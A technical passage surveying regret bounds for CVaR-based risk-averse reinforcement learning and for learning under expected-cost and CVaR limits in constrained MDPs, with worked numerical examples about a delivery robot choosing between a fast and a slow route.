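The Hoeffding bonus is large enough to cover a change of up to 1 in the expected shortfall at every step, which is usually far too cautious. Wang and colleagues propose a second bonus, based on Bernstein's inequality, which is smaller when the estimated shortfall varies little between the possible next states. Over an episode, the true variances at each step add up to at most the variance of the final shortfall, which removes a factor of √H from the leading term of the regret bound.

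The true shortfalls are unknown, so the agent computes the variance from its own estimates, which may be wrong. To allow for this, CVaR-UCBVI keeps a second table in which it adds the bonus instead of subtracting it. With high probability, the true optimal shortfall lies between the two tables' values. The algorithm makes the bonus larger where these values are far apart. Unlike the Hoeffding bonus, the Bernstein bonus depends on the threshold b, since the same next state may cause a shortfall under one threshold and none under another.

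The table compares the leading rates for returns between 0 and 1, without constants and logarithms. The last column sets the Bernstein rate to 1.

| Algorithm | Source of optimism | Leading rate | Relative size for S = H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Probability moved to an imaginary state | √(S³AHK)/α | 32 |
| CVaR-UCBVI, Hoeffding | Bonus based on visit counts | √(SAHK)/α | 3.2 |
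| CVaR-UCBVI, Bernstein | Bonus based on visit counts and variance | √(SAK)/α | 1 |

Average regret per episode falls like 1/√K, so a rate 32 times larger means about 1,000 times as many episodes to reach the same average. The 1/α in the Bernstein row comes from bounding the variance of the final shortfall by 1, and a sharper variance bound reduces it to 1/√α.

The Bernstein bound also has lower-order terms that scale as (SAHK^(1/4) + S²AH)/α. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading term exceeds the K^(1/4) term only when K is above S²A²H⁴, which is 16 million episodes for 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode.

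## How fast must regret grow as the tail shrinks?

Regret should grow as α shrinks, because fewer episodes carry information about the tail. How fast it must grow was unsettled in 2023. Wang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(SAK/α) in many-step problems, but their general upper bound for CVaR-UCBVI was Õ(√(SAK)/α). The two bounds differ by a factor of 1/√α.

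The gap is wider when counted in episodes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, bringing the average regret per episode down to ε takes SA/(αε²) episodes according to the lower bound and SA/(α²ε²) according to the upper bound. At α = 0.05, the second number is twenty times the first. In August 2026, Chen showed that the lower bound has the right dependence on α once K is large enough. Chen kept the same algorithm and changed only the analysis of its variance.

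### A bandit inside a tree

The lower bound comes from a tree-shaped MDP whose states are the nodes. The agent starts at the root, and each of the A actions leads with certainty to a different node on the next level. The tree has H levels, and the agent gets no reward until the last one, where its action earns a reward of 1 with a probability that depends on the node and the action, and 0 otherwise.

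The agent learns nothing about the rewards on its way down, so each sequence of H actions is in effect one arm of a bandit with A^H arms. The tree has S = 1 + A + ... + A^(H−1) states, and multiplying this sum by A − 1 gives A^H − 1. With A^H arms in place of A, the bandit lower bound therefore becomes

√((A^H − 1)K/α) / (24e) = √(S(A − 1)K/α) / (24e).

For example, 4 actions and 3 levels give 21 states and 64 sequences, and 64 − 1 = 21 × (4 − 1). The horizon H does not appear separately because returns lie between 0 and 1.

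Wang and colleagues again state too weak a condition on K. The construction needs at least S(A − 1)/(2α) episodes, or 630 for the 21-state tree at α = 0.05.

The tree does not quite match the setting of the upper bound. A and H determine the number of states, so a tree with 4 actions and 10 levels has 349,525 of them. The only unknowns in the tree are the reward probabilities, whereas CVaR-UCBVI is given the rewards and learns the transitions.

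Both mismatches are easy to repair. If the final action leads to either a good state or a bad state with an unknown probability, the unknown quantity becomes a transition probability. The good state gives a reward of 1 and then leads to the bad state, which gives no reward and lasts until the episode ends. The tree also doesn't need to be complete, because any tree with n nodes and A actions at each node has n(A − 1) + 1 complete paths. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, 8 states can form the tree, which gives 25 paths and a lower bound of √(24K/α) / (24e). At α = 0.05, this is about 34 after 10,000 episodes.

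### From one-step variances to the final shortfall

For the upper bound, regret is at most the sum of the estimation gaps divided by α, and the bonuses along the way control those gaps. The main part of the Bernstein bonus is

√(2L × one-step variance / N(s, a)).

The one-step variance measures how much the expected final shortfall differs between the possible next states. To add up these bonuses, Wang and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

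Σ √(variance / N) ≤ √(Σ 1/N) × √(Σ variance),

where the sums run over all KH steps that the agent takes. The sum of 1/N is at most about SA, up to a logarithm. The regret therefore depends on how large the sum of the variances can be.

Each variance can be as large as 1/4, the maximum for a quantity between 0 and 1, but their total over an episode is also at most 1/4 on average. To see why, let Y be the shortfall at the end of an episode. Each reward and each new state updates the expected value of Y, until it equals Y itself. By the law of total variance, the variance of Y is the sum of the expected variances of these updates. The proofs round both 1/4 bounds up to 1.

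Suppose the agent enters a risky state with probability 0.1 and a safe one otherwise. The final shortfall is 1 or 0 with equal probability from the risky state, and always 0 from the safe state. At the first step, the expected shortfall moves from 0.05 to either 0.5 or 0, which has a variance of 0.0225. The second step has a variance of 0.25 in the risky state and 0 in the safe state, or 0.025 on average. The total is 0.0475, which equals the variance of the final shortfall, since the shortfall is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

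The bonus averages over rewards before taking the variance over next states. This can only reduce the variance, so the law still gives an upper bound. The table shows how the leading rate depends on the variance bound used.

| Bound on the variance | Sum over K episodes | Leading rate of regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step | HK | √(SAHK)/α |
| 1 for the final shortfall | K | √(SAK)/α |
| α for the final shortfall | αK | √(SAK/α) |

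The first row is the rate for the Hoeffding bonus, and the second is the general Bernstein rate from 2023. The third would match the lower bound.

As in the bandit, the variance would be at most α if the threshold were the VaR of the policy the agent plays. But CVaR-UCBVI chooses its threshold b̂ from optimistic estimates, and b̂ may be far from that VaR.

### The density assumption

Wang and colleagues closed the gap for problems in which every policy has a continuously distributed return with a density of at least p_min. Their proof shows that b̂ must then approach the VaR. For the policy played in an episode, let X be the return, let b* be its VaR, and let

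f(b) = b − E[(b − X)^+] / α.

The optimistic estimate of f is at least f(b) at every threshold b, and b̂ maximises the estimate, so the estimate at b̂ is at least f(b*). It exceeds f(b̂) by W/α, where W is the true expected shortfall minus the estimated one. Choosing b̂ instead of b* therefore lowers f by at most W/α.

The density determines how far apart two thresholds with similar values can be. The second derivative of f is minus the density divided by α, so moving a distance x away from b* lowers f by at least p_min x² / (2α). Combining the two bounds gives

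(b̂ − b*)² ≤ 2W / p_min.

The variance of the shortfall at b̂ is then at most 2α + 4W/p_min. As the agent learns, W shrinks and this bound approaches 2α, which is the desired order. The leading term of the regret bound is therefore 12eL√(SAK/α), and p_min affects only the lower-order terms.

The assumption rules out every problem with finitely many possible returns, including the trees used to prove the lower bound, so the matching upper and lower bounds did not apply to the same problems. It also limits the CVaR any policy can achieve. If p_min = 0.1, every policy has a return below 0.5 in at least 5% of episodes, and its CVaR at α = 0.05 is at most 0.25.

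Wang and colleagues assumed it because quantiles can be impossible to estimate when returns are discrete. For example, the median of a fair coin with sides 0 and 1 is 0 under the usual convention, but the sample median of any odd number of tosses is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their bandit proof does not need to locate the quantile. They considered the same approach for MDPs but could not show that the terms in the analogous decomposition were small enough.

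### The variance at the chosen threshold

Chen's proof never compares b̂ with the VaR. It starts from the threshold 0. Rewards are nonnegative, so no return can fall short of 0 and the true expected shortfall at this threshold is zero. The algorithm's estimate lies between zero and the smallest true shortfall, so it is also zero. The threshold 0 therefore has a score of

0 − 0/α = 0.

The algorithm picks the threshold with the highest score, so the score of b̂ is at least 0:

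b̂ − V̂_1(s_1, b̂)/α ≥ 0.

Rearranging gives V̂_1(s_1, b̂) ≤ αb̂ ≤ α, so the estimated shortfall at the chosen threshold is at most α for any distribution of returns.

The next step turns a small mean into a small variance. The final shortfall Y = (b̂ − X)^+ lies between 0 and 1, so Y² ≤ Y. Hence

Var(Y) ≤ E[Y²] ≤ E[Y].

The true mean E[Y] equals the estimated shortfall plus the estimation gap W. Together, these facts give

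Var(Y) ≤ α + W.

For example, suppose α = 0.05 and the algorithm chooses b̂ = 0.8 with an estimated shortfall of 0.03, for a score of 0.2. If the true shortfall is 0.13, then W = 0.10 and the variance is at most 0.13. If it is 0.04, close to the estimate, the variance is at most 0.04, so the variance can be large only while the estimates are poor.

The argument also works when much of the probability sits exactly at the threshold. In the earlier example, the return is 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise, and every threshold between 0 and 1 is optimal. If the algorithm chooses b̂ = 1, the return is at or below the threshold with probability 1. The general proof from 2023 bounds the variance by this probability, so it gives a bound of 1. But a return equal to the threshold causes no shortfall, so Y is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise. Its variance is therefore α(1 − α), or 0.0475 at α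 = 0.05.

Summed over all episodes, the variances are at most αK plus the sum of the gaps W. A cruder calculation, which ignores the variances, already bounds the sum of the gaps by Õ(√(SAHK) + S²AH), so the argument is not circular. This sum grows more slowly than αK for a fixed α. Substituting the total into the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 25L√(SAK/α) + 300L²SAHK^(1/4)/α + 400L³S²AH/α,

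where L = log(HSAK/δ), or 1 if that is larger. The leading constant of 25 is lower than the 12e ≈ 33 in the result that needed a density. Chen also extends the argument to the CVaR case of a more general reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning.

A small mean also reduces regret in ordinary problems with costs. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a leading regret term of √(SAH²Kc*), where c* is the expected total cost of the best policy and the total can be as large as H. In the CVaR problem, the shortfall takes the place of the cost.

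The proof still holds when rewards are rounded to a grid, because 0 is a grid point. But Wang and colleagues suggest a grid spacing of 1/√K, and the published bound on the rounding loss is then H√K/α, which brings back the factor of 1/α. The sharper estimate given earlier removes that factor again.

### When the leading term dominates

An algorithm is minimax-optimal if its worst-case regret matches the best that any algorithm can guarantee, usually up to constants and logarithms. Chen claims this for CVaR-UCBVI with the Bernstein bonus only in the "leading-order regime", where K is large enough for √(SAK/α) to exceed the other two terms. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that requires

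K ≥ S²A²H⁴/α² and K ≥ S³AH²/α.

The first condition comes from comparing √(SAK/α) with SAHK^(1/4)/α. Dividing both by K^(1/4) and raising the results to the fourth power gives the number of episodes. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, the two conditions are as follows.

| α | Episodes to exceed the K^(1/4) term | Episodes to exceed the S²AH term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 million | 400,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.4 billion | 8 million |
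| 0.01 | 160 billion | 40 million |

The first column grows like 1/α², so the leading rate takes longest to apply when the tail is small, which is where the improvement from 1/α to 1/√α is greatest. If α shrinks as K grows, the leading rate may never apply. When α is proportional to 1/√K, the first two terms of the bound both grow like K^(3/4), and when α shrinks faster than 1/√K, the lower-order terms dominate.

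Much of the 6.4 billion comes from loose rounding in the proof. Wang and colleagues derive terms of order (SAH)^(3/4) K^(1/4) and SA^(3/4) (HK)^(1/4), then round them up to SAHK^(1/4). Without this rounding, the leading term would dominate after about SAH³/α² episodes, or 16 million in the example.

Constants and logarithms change the figure in the opposite direction. With the constants in Chen's theorem and δ = 0.05, the leading term becomes the largest term only after about 1.5 × 10^21 episodes. The whole bound first drops below K, the largest possible regret, after about 8 trillion episodes. The Hoeffding bound has a worse rate but smaller lower-order terms, and with the published constants it stays below Chen's bound until about 10^18 episodes. These numbers describe the proofs' worst-case guarantees, and the algorithm may learn much faster.

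Minimax optimality also concerns the hardest environment for each K, so it does not imply that CVaR-UCBVI has the lowest possible regret in a particular warehouse, where the variances may be far below α. The upper bound still depends on the earlier assumptions about the environment, such as known reward distributions.

### Can the waiting time be removed?

An algorithm's burn-in cost is the number of episodes it takes to reach the optimal rate. Researchers have spent years reducing this cost for expected reward. Zhang and colleagues compare earlier algorithms in the setting where transition probabilities may differ between steps. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, UCB-VI reaches the optimal rate after 4 million episodes, UCB-Adv after about 2.6 × 10^35, and the original version of MVP after 40,000.

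Zhang and colleagues then prove that a modified version of MVP has regret of order min{√(SAH³K), HK}, up to logarithms, for every K ≥ 1. This matches the lower bound from the first episode onward, with no burn-in period. Earlier proofs needed far more data because they had to control errors in an estimated transition model with about S² entries. The same difficulty produces the S²AH term in the CVaR bound. The MVP theorem does not carry over directly to CVaR, because it would treat each combination of a state and a tracking-variable value as a separate state.

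Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, study agents that act in one endless run without resets. Let D be the most that the starting state can change cumulative reward under the best policy. They prove that an algorithm cannot have lower-order terms smaller than D²SA unless it knows D in advance. If it does, those terms can be reduced to grow only in proportion to D.

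For CVaR, the lower bound of √(SAK/α) does not account for the extra terms in the upper bound. In the repaired ten-state example at α = 0.05, the lower bound applies after 240 episodes, but the leading term of the upper bound dominates only after billions. Between those points, the two bounds do not determine the best possible rate.

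## How are limits on expected cost learned?

Most known regret bounds for learning under a cost limit apply to expected cost, which is the CVaR at α = 1. With this limit the agent needs no tracking variable, and methods for tail limits build on those for this simpler case. Below, J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π, and the limit is J(π) ≤ d. The published rates assume rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, so totals can reach H.

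### Planning as a linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy, q_h(s, a), is the probability that at step h the agent is in state s and takes action a. It turns both the expected return and the expected cost into weighted sums:

V(π) = Σ q_h(s, a) r_h(s, a) and J(π) = Σ q_h(s, a) c_h(s, a),

where the sums run over all steps, states and actions, and c_h(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s. Both are linear in q. The numbers q must be nonnegative and must conserve probability, so the chance of being in a state equals the chance of arriving there from the step before:

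Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′, a′} P_{h−1}(s | s′, a′) q_{h−1}(s′, a′).

At the first step, all the probability is on the starting state. These conditions are linear too, so finding the best policy within the limit is a linear program with SAH unknowns, or 400 for 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. Under the policy given by the solution, the agent in state s at step h takes action a with probability q_h(s, a) / Σ_{a′} q_h(s, a′).

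How much cost the agent can incur in one state without exceeding the limit depends on the cost it incurs in others, so backward computation alone does not solve this problem. The best policy may also have to randomise. Suppose a robot's fast route delivers 12 parcels at an expected cost of 20, its slow route delivers 8 at no cost, and the limit on expected cost is d = 10. If the robot takes the fast route with probability q, it delivers 8 + 4q parcels on average at an expected cost of 20q. The best choice is the largest q that the limit allows, q = 1/2, which delivers 10 parcels on average.

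### A price on cost

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a price λ ≥ 0, also called the dual variable:

L(π, λ) = V(π) + λ(d − J(π)).

For a fixed multiplier λ, the agent faces an ordinary problem with reward r − λc at each step, which backward induction can solve. The maximum of the Lagrangian L over policies is at least V(π*), because the best permitted policy π* has an expected cost of at most d. Strong duality holds because the problem is a linear program, so this maximum equals V(π*) at the right λ.

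For the robot, L = 8 + 10λ + q(4 − 20λ). Its maximum over q is 12 − 10λ when λ is below 0.2 and 8 + 10λ when λ is above 0.2. The smallest value of this maximum is 10, at λ = 0.2, which matches the 10 parcels found directly.

Slater's condition requires some policy to have an expected cost strictly below d. If π_0 is a policy with the largest margin M = d − J(π_0), then V(π*) ≥ V(π_0) + λ*M at the optimal price λ*, and so

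λ* ≤ (V(π*) − V(π_0)) / M ≤ H/M.

The slow route has a margin of 10, so λ* ≤ (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2, which is its exact value. When the margin M is tiny, λ* can be very large, so many regret bounds contain 1/M.

A learner that knows the right Lagrange multiplier can still choose the wrong policy, because at λ = 0.2 both routes and every mixture of them have the same Lagrangian value, but only some of them meet the limit.

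### An optimistic linear program

The learning agent has to estimate the transition probabilities and costs. Before each episode, the algorithm OptCMDP, by Efroni and colleagues, computes a margin of error for every estimate. It then searches over all policies and all plausible transition probabilities together, using the highest plausible rewards and the lowest plausible costs.

Searching over policies and transition probabilities together would multiply one set of unknowns by the other, which is not linear. OptCMDP therefore uses z_h(s, a, s′), the joint probability of being in state s, taking action a and moving to state s′ at step h. Each transition probability is then a ratio of z values, and requiring it to lie within its margin of error becomes a linear inequality. The program has S²AH unknowns, or 4,000 in the ten-state example.

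With high probability, the true environment is among the plausible ones. The best permitted policy π* is then always available to the search, so the chosen policy π_k has an estimated return V̂(π_k) of at least V(π*), and its estimated cost Ĵ(π_k) is at most d. It follows that

V(π*) − V(π_k) ≤ V̂(π_k) − V(π_k),

J(π_k) − d ≤ J(π_k) − Ĵ(π_k).

The right-hand sides are estimation errors, which shrink as the agent visits more states and actions. The bounds hold in each episode separately, so the proof covers positive regret and positive violation without offsetting one episode against another. Both are of order H²√(S³AK), as Liu and colleagues restate the result. The theorem assumes that some policy meets the limit, but it doesn't need Slater's condition.

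A variant called OptCMDP-bonus needs less computation. It uses the observed transition frequencies and accounts for all the uncertainty with bonuses, which brings the program back to SAH unknowns. Its regret bound has the same leading rate but much larger lower-order terms.

### Learning the price

Even the smaller program becomes expensive when there are many states. Primal-dual methods avoid it by learning the price along with the policy. Before each episode, the agent uses the current price λ_k to combine reward and cost into one signal. In the dual algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, it then finds the best policy for that signal under optimistic estimates. Afterwards it updates the price:

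λ_{k+1} = max{ λ_k + η(Ĵ(π_k) − d), 0 }.

The Lagrange multiplier rises after an episode whose estimated cost is above the limit and falls after one below it, with a step size η proportional to 1/√K. A variant that needs even less computation evaluates the current policy and shifts some probability towards the actions that look better, instead of solving for the best policy.

To bound the regret of the dual algorithm, compare π_k with π*. Since π_k is best at the current price,

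V(π*) − V̂(π_k) ≤ λ_k (d − Ĵ(π_k)).

Squaring the price update gives λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² − 2ηλ_k(d − Ĵ(π_k)) + η²H². When these inequalities are added up over all episodes, the squared prices cancel, except for the first and the last. With a starting price of zero, this leaves

Σ_k λ_k (d − Ĵ(π_k)) ≤ ηKH²/2,

which grows like √K. The estimation errors V̂(π_k) − V(π_k) add another term of order √K.

The Lagrange multiplier also reflects past violations. Each update raises it by at least η(Ĵ(π_k) − d), so the estimated excesses sum to at most its final value divided by η. If the multiplier stays bounded, this sum also grows no faster than √K.

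Both arguments bound only totals across episodes, so episodes above the limit can be offset by episodes below it. Efroni and colleagues suspected that this limitation was not just a result of how they wrote their proof.

### How oscillation hides violations

Learning can go wrong even if the robot knows both routes perfectly. Suppose the Lagrange multiplier starts at zero and η = 0.015, so that each episode changes it by 0.15.

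| Episode | Price | Best route | Excess over d | Signed violation so far | Positive violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.15 | fast | +10 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.30 | slow | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.15 | fast | +10 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.30 | slow | −10 | 10 | 30 |

The robot keeps alternating between the two routes. After 1,000 episodes its signed violation is 20, but its positive violation is 5,010. It takes each route about half the time, which matches the optimal mixture on average, but it never follows that mixture in any single episode. With a step size one-tenth as large, the Lagrange multiplier eventually moves between 0.195 and 0.21, and the robot still switches routes.

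Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, found similar oscillations in simulations with five states, five actions and five steps. They generated a cost that conflicted with the reward, since otherwise the agent could meet the limit easily. A larger step size made the standard primal-dual method oscillate faster, but no step size made the oscillations smaller.

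### Damping the oscillation

Müller and colleagues gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with sublinear positive regret and violation. It adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ × (entropy of π + λ²/2).

Entropy measures how random the policy's actions are, so the entropy term encourages the agent to randomize. The λ² term discourages large values of the multiplier λ. With both terms, there is a single best pair of policy and λ, and the updates move towards it instead of circling around it.

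This pair differs slightly from the solution of the original problem. With τ = 0.5, the robot takes the fast route with probability 0.505, and the multiplier λ is just under 0.2. The expected cost is then 10.1, which exceeds the limit by about 0.1 in every episode. In general, the excess is τλ when λ is positive. A smaller τ reduces the excess but also weakens the damping.

The proof tracks the distance to the best pair of policy and Lagrange multiplier, measured by the KL divergence between the policies plus half the squared difference between the multipliers. This distance shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ per episode, while the finite step size and the estimation errors add to it. The proof achieves the best balance with τ = K^(−1/7) and η proportional to K^(−5/7), which makes both positive sums of order K^(13/14), or about K^0.93.

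At this rate, halving the average violation takes about 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many if total violation grew as √K. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, and its settings depend on the margin M. In the simulations, the damped method settled on a good policy within the limit, but with settings chosen by experiment. With the theorem's settings, the benefit would take many episodes to appear.

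*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* later improved the rate to √K for both the sum of positive regrets and the sum of positive violations, without using a linear program. Its algorithm combines a method designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes with an update of the Lagrange multiplier based on confidence bounds.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) proves √K regret and √K positive violation without Slater's condition, even if the rewards change arbitrarily. The result therefore covers a robot with a limit of d = 0, where the slow route meets the limit with no margin. Much like OptCMDP, the algorithm searches directly over occupancy measures that meet an optimistic estimate of the limit, rather than using a Lagrange multiplier. These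 bounds require the costs to come from a fixed distribution. If the costs can also change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee both sublinear regret and sublinear violation.

### Tightening the limit

The methods described so far treat costs optimistically, so they can break the limit while learning. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues' algorithm OptPess-LP is optimistic about rewards but pessimistic about costs. It requires a known policy π_0 whose expected cost is below d by a known margin m.

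At first, the pessimistic cost estimates may be so high that no policy appears to meet the limit. The agent therefore plays π_0 until the pessimistic estimate of π_0's cost falls below d − m/2. After that, the agent uses a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic return among those with a pessimistic cost of at most d. With high probability, every policy the agent plays meets the limit.

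The program may exclude π*. Suppose the limit is 10, and the pessimistic costs of π* and π_0 are 12 and 4. A mixture that plays π* with probability 0.75 and π_0 otherwise has a pessimistic cost of 10, which meets the limit. If π* delivers 10 parcels and π_0 delivers 8, the mixture delivers half a parcel less than π* on average.

In general, if the pessimistic cost of π* exceeds d by u, the mixture needs to include π_0 with probability at most about 2u/m, which lowers the return by at most 2uH/m. OptPess-LP adds enough to its reward bonuses to cover this loss, so the estimated return of the chosen policy is still at least V(π*). The larger bonuses raise the leading term of the regret to H³√(S³AK)/m. OptPess-LP can also play π_0 for on the order of H⁴S³A/m² episodes, or 40 million in the ten-state example with m = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

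Kitamura and colleagues list a later regret bound of √(S²AH⁵K)/m for finite state spaces, where m is the known margin. They note that the bounds for all the safe algorithms they compare include √K divided by this margin, and they leave open whether the factor of 1/m is necessary.

If the agent knows that some policy has an expected cost of d − m, but not which one, OptPess-PrimalDual can still keep the signed violation below a constant of order H⁵S³A/m². For m = 1, H⁵S³A/m² is about 400 million in the same example. In episode k, the algorithm lowers the cost limit by an amount proportional to 1/√k. Over K episodes, these reductions add up to order √K, enough to cancel the estimation errors and the growth of the Lagrange multiplier.

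### Near-constant positive violation

Under positive violation, a large reduction in one episode cannot offset an excess in another. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) introduces FlexDOME, an algorithm that therefore uses a reduction that covers the error in each episode separately. FlexDOME also uses the damping terms of Müller and colleagues, but weakens them over time.

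The excess in episode k is at most

[ learning error + damping bias − reduction ]^+.

The learning error and the damping bias fall at least as fast as k^(−1/6), up to logarithms. If the reduction in the cost limit falls at the same rate, with a large enough constant, expected cost stops exceeding the original limit after an initial period. Positive violation is then Õ(1), so it grows at most logarithmically. In exchange, the agent gives up some return in every episode, and its positive regret is Õ(K^(5/6)).

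The agent does not need to know a safe policy, but the algorithm uses the margin M to cap the penalty weight. The initial period can be extremely long. The proof allows a violation of up to H in each of roughly the first (H³B)³ episodes, where B depends on the size of the problem. With H = 10, that is a billion episodes even if B = 1. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the reduction by 10^(−5) in their experiments because the theoretical value was too cautious. Violations stayed near zero, but these runs did not test the reduction that the theorem requires.

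### How many episodes does a good final policy take?

If violations during training are acceptable, the signed sum of violations is enough. A policy drawn uniformly at random from the K training policies has an expected cost equal to their average, so it exceeds the limit by the signed sum divided by K.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, use this to prove two bounds for problems with one limit and known rewards and costs. Learning a policy whose return is within ε of the best and whose cost exceeds d by at most ε takes on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, which matches the lower bound for learning without any limit. If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to the order of SAH⁵/(ε²M²).

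The extra factor H²/M² comes from tightening the limit. Lowering the limit by Δ can reduce the return by ΔH/M, so Δ can be at most about εM/H. The average estimation error, about √(SAH³/K), must be smaller than Δ, and solving for K gives the stated number of episodes. In the ten-state example with ε = M = 1, this factor raises the requirement from 40,000 to 4 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A matching lower bound holds even for agents that can sample any state and action they choose.

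Earlier algorithms needed more data partly because the limit makes the whole policy depend on the estimated transition probabilities at every step, so the errors are hard to separate. Liu, Li and Yang fix the Lagrange multiplier during each backward computation, so that the estimated value of later steps does not depend on the transition estimate for the current one. They also restrict the multipliers to a grid and update the transition estimates only when a visit count doubles, which keeps the number of cases in the proof manageable.

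### No violation in linear models

The safe linear programs above become impractical when there are many states. Kitamura and colleagues extend the guarantee of no violation in any episode to linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are linear functions of F known features of each state and action. They assume that there is only one limit and that the agent knows the rewards, the costs, a safe policy and that policy's margin m.

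The OPSE-LCMDP algorithm scores each action by adding an optimistic estimate of its return to a weight times a pessimistic estimate of its safety, and chooses actions with higher scores more often. A larger weight makes the policy more cautious. Before each episode, the algorithm uses bisection to find a small weight for which the pessimistic estimate meets the limit. If even the largest weight fails, it plays the safe policy, which happens in at most about F³H⁴ log K / m² episodes.

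The leading term of the regret is √(F⁵H⁸K)/m, up to logarithms, where K is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each. The computing time does not depend on the number of states. An earlier algorithm for linear MDPs, which also allowed violations, needed computing time of order K^H, which is 10^40 for 10,000 episodes of 10 steps.

The new bound is loose for small problems. The linear model covers every finite MDP if it uses one feature per state-action pair. With those features, the bound's leading term in the ten-state example is about 16,000 times the finite-state rate of √(S²AH⁵K)/m.

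## What changes when the limit is on the tail of the cost?

Methods for expected-cost limits rely on a property of averages that CVaR lacks. If two policies each have an expected cost of 10, an agent that tosses a coin to choose between them also has an expected cost of 10. The permitted policies therefore form a convex set, which makes planning a linear program and gives strong duality.

### A forbidden mixture of two permitted policies

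Suppose policy A always costs 10, while policy B costs 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. At α = 0.10, A has a CVaR of 10. Half of B's worst 10% of episodes cost 20 and half cost nothing, so B also has a CVaR of 10. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between A and B, the cost is 20 with probability 0.025, 10 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The CVaR is then

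(0.025 × 20 + 0.075 × 10) / 0.10 = 12.5.

With a limit of d = 10, both policies are permitted, but a coin toss between them is not. B's tail includes zeros, which keep its CVaR down. In the mixture's tail, A's costs of 10 replace those zeros and push the CVaR above the limit.

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that this happens in general. For a fixed threshold b, the value of b + E[(C − b)^+]/α for a mixture of two policies is the average of their values. CVaR is the minimum over b, but the mixture has a single threshold for both policies, and the best threshold for one may be poor for the other. The CVaR of a mixture is therefore at least the average of the two CVaRs, and often higher.

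### The duality gap

In the earlier robot example, the slow route delivers 8 parcels at no cost and the fast route delivers 12. If every trip on the fast route costs exactly 20, the best policy under a limit of 10 on expected cost takes the fast route in half of episodes and delivers 10 parcels on average. Under the same limit on CVaR at α = 0.10, taking the fast route with probability q gives a CVaR of 200q for q up to 0.1, and 20 for larger q. The robot can therefore take the fast route in only 5% of episodes, and it delivers 8.2 parcels on average.

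The Lagrangian with multiplier λ is 8 + 4q + λ(10 − CVaR). It equals 8 + 10λ for the slow route and 12 − 10λ for the fast one, and no mixture exceeds the larger of these. This maximum is smallest at λ = 0.2, where both routes score 10. Strong duality would require it to equal 8.2, the value of the best permitted policy, so the duality gap is 1.8 parcels. At every λ, at least one pure route scores higher than the best permitted policy, so a robot that maximizes the Lagrangian never chooses that policy.

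A primal-dual learner that alternated between the routes would average a return of 10 and a CVaR of 10. Its regret would be −1.8 per episode and its signed violation about zero, so it would beat the best permitted policy by these measures. Yet half of its episodes would cost 20, and the worst 10% of all its episodes would average twice the limit.

The gap also removes the bound on the Lagrange multiplier, which is the penalty per unit of excess cost. Under an expected-cost limit, if some policy has a safety margin M, the optimal multiplier is at most H/M. Suppose the fast route always costs 10.001. Under an expected-cost limit of 10, the robot can take it almost every time. Under the CVaR limit, it can take it in just under 10% of episodes, which gives 8.4 parcels. Exceeding the CVaR limit by 0.001 raises the return from 8.4 to 12, so the multiplier would have to be at least 3,600 parcels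 per unit of excess to deter it, even though the slow route still has a margin of 10.

### Linear once the threshold is fixed

A policy has a CVaR of at most d exactly when some threshold b satisfies b + E[(C − b)^+]/α ≤ d, which rearranges to

E[(C − b)^+] ≤ α(d − b).

For a fixed b, the right side is constant. The left side is an expected cost in the augmented MDP, where the agent incurs the whole excess at the end of the episode. The left side is therefore linear in the occupancy measure over states, tracking variables and actions, so finding the best policy is again a linear program with strong duality. The table shows the expected excess of the two policies and their mixture for d = 10 and α = 0.10.

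| Threshold b | Allowed excess α(d − b) | Policy A | Policy B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.75 | 2.875 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Policy A meets the condition only at b = 10 and policy B only at b = 0, while the coin toss does not meet it at any threshold. Each threshold permits a convex set of policies, and the set of all permitted policies is the union of these sets. The non-convexity therefore comes only from the choice of b, which is a single number. If costs are nonnegative, b only needs to be searched between 0 and d, because the allowed excess is negative above d and a negative threshold is never better than 0.

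For the robot with the fast route that costs 20, the threshold b = 0 allows an expected excess of 1. The condition 20q ≤ 1 then gives the correct answer, q = 0.05 and 8.2 parcels. The Lagrangian failed because it let the threshold change with the multiplier.

*Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) already uses this idea for planning in a known environment. It fixes a threshold, solves a linear program over the occupancy measures of an augmented MDP, and repeats this for other thresholds.

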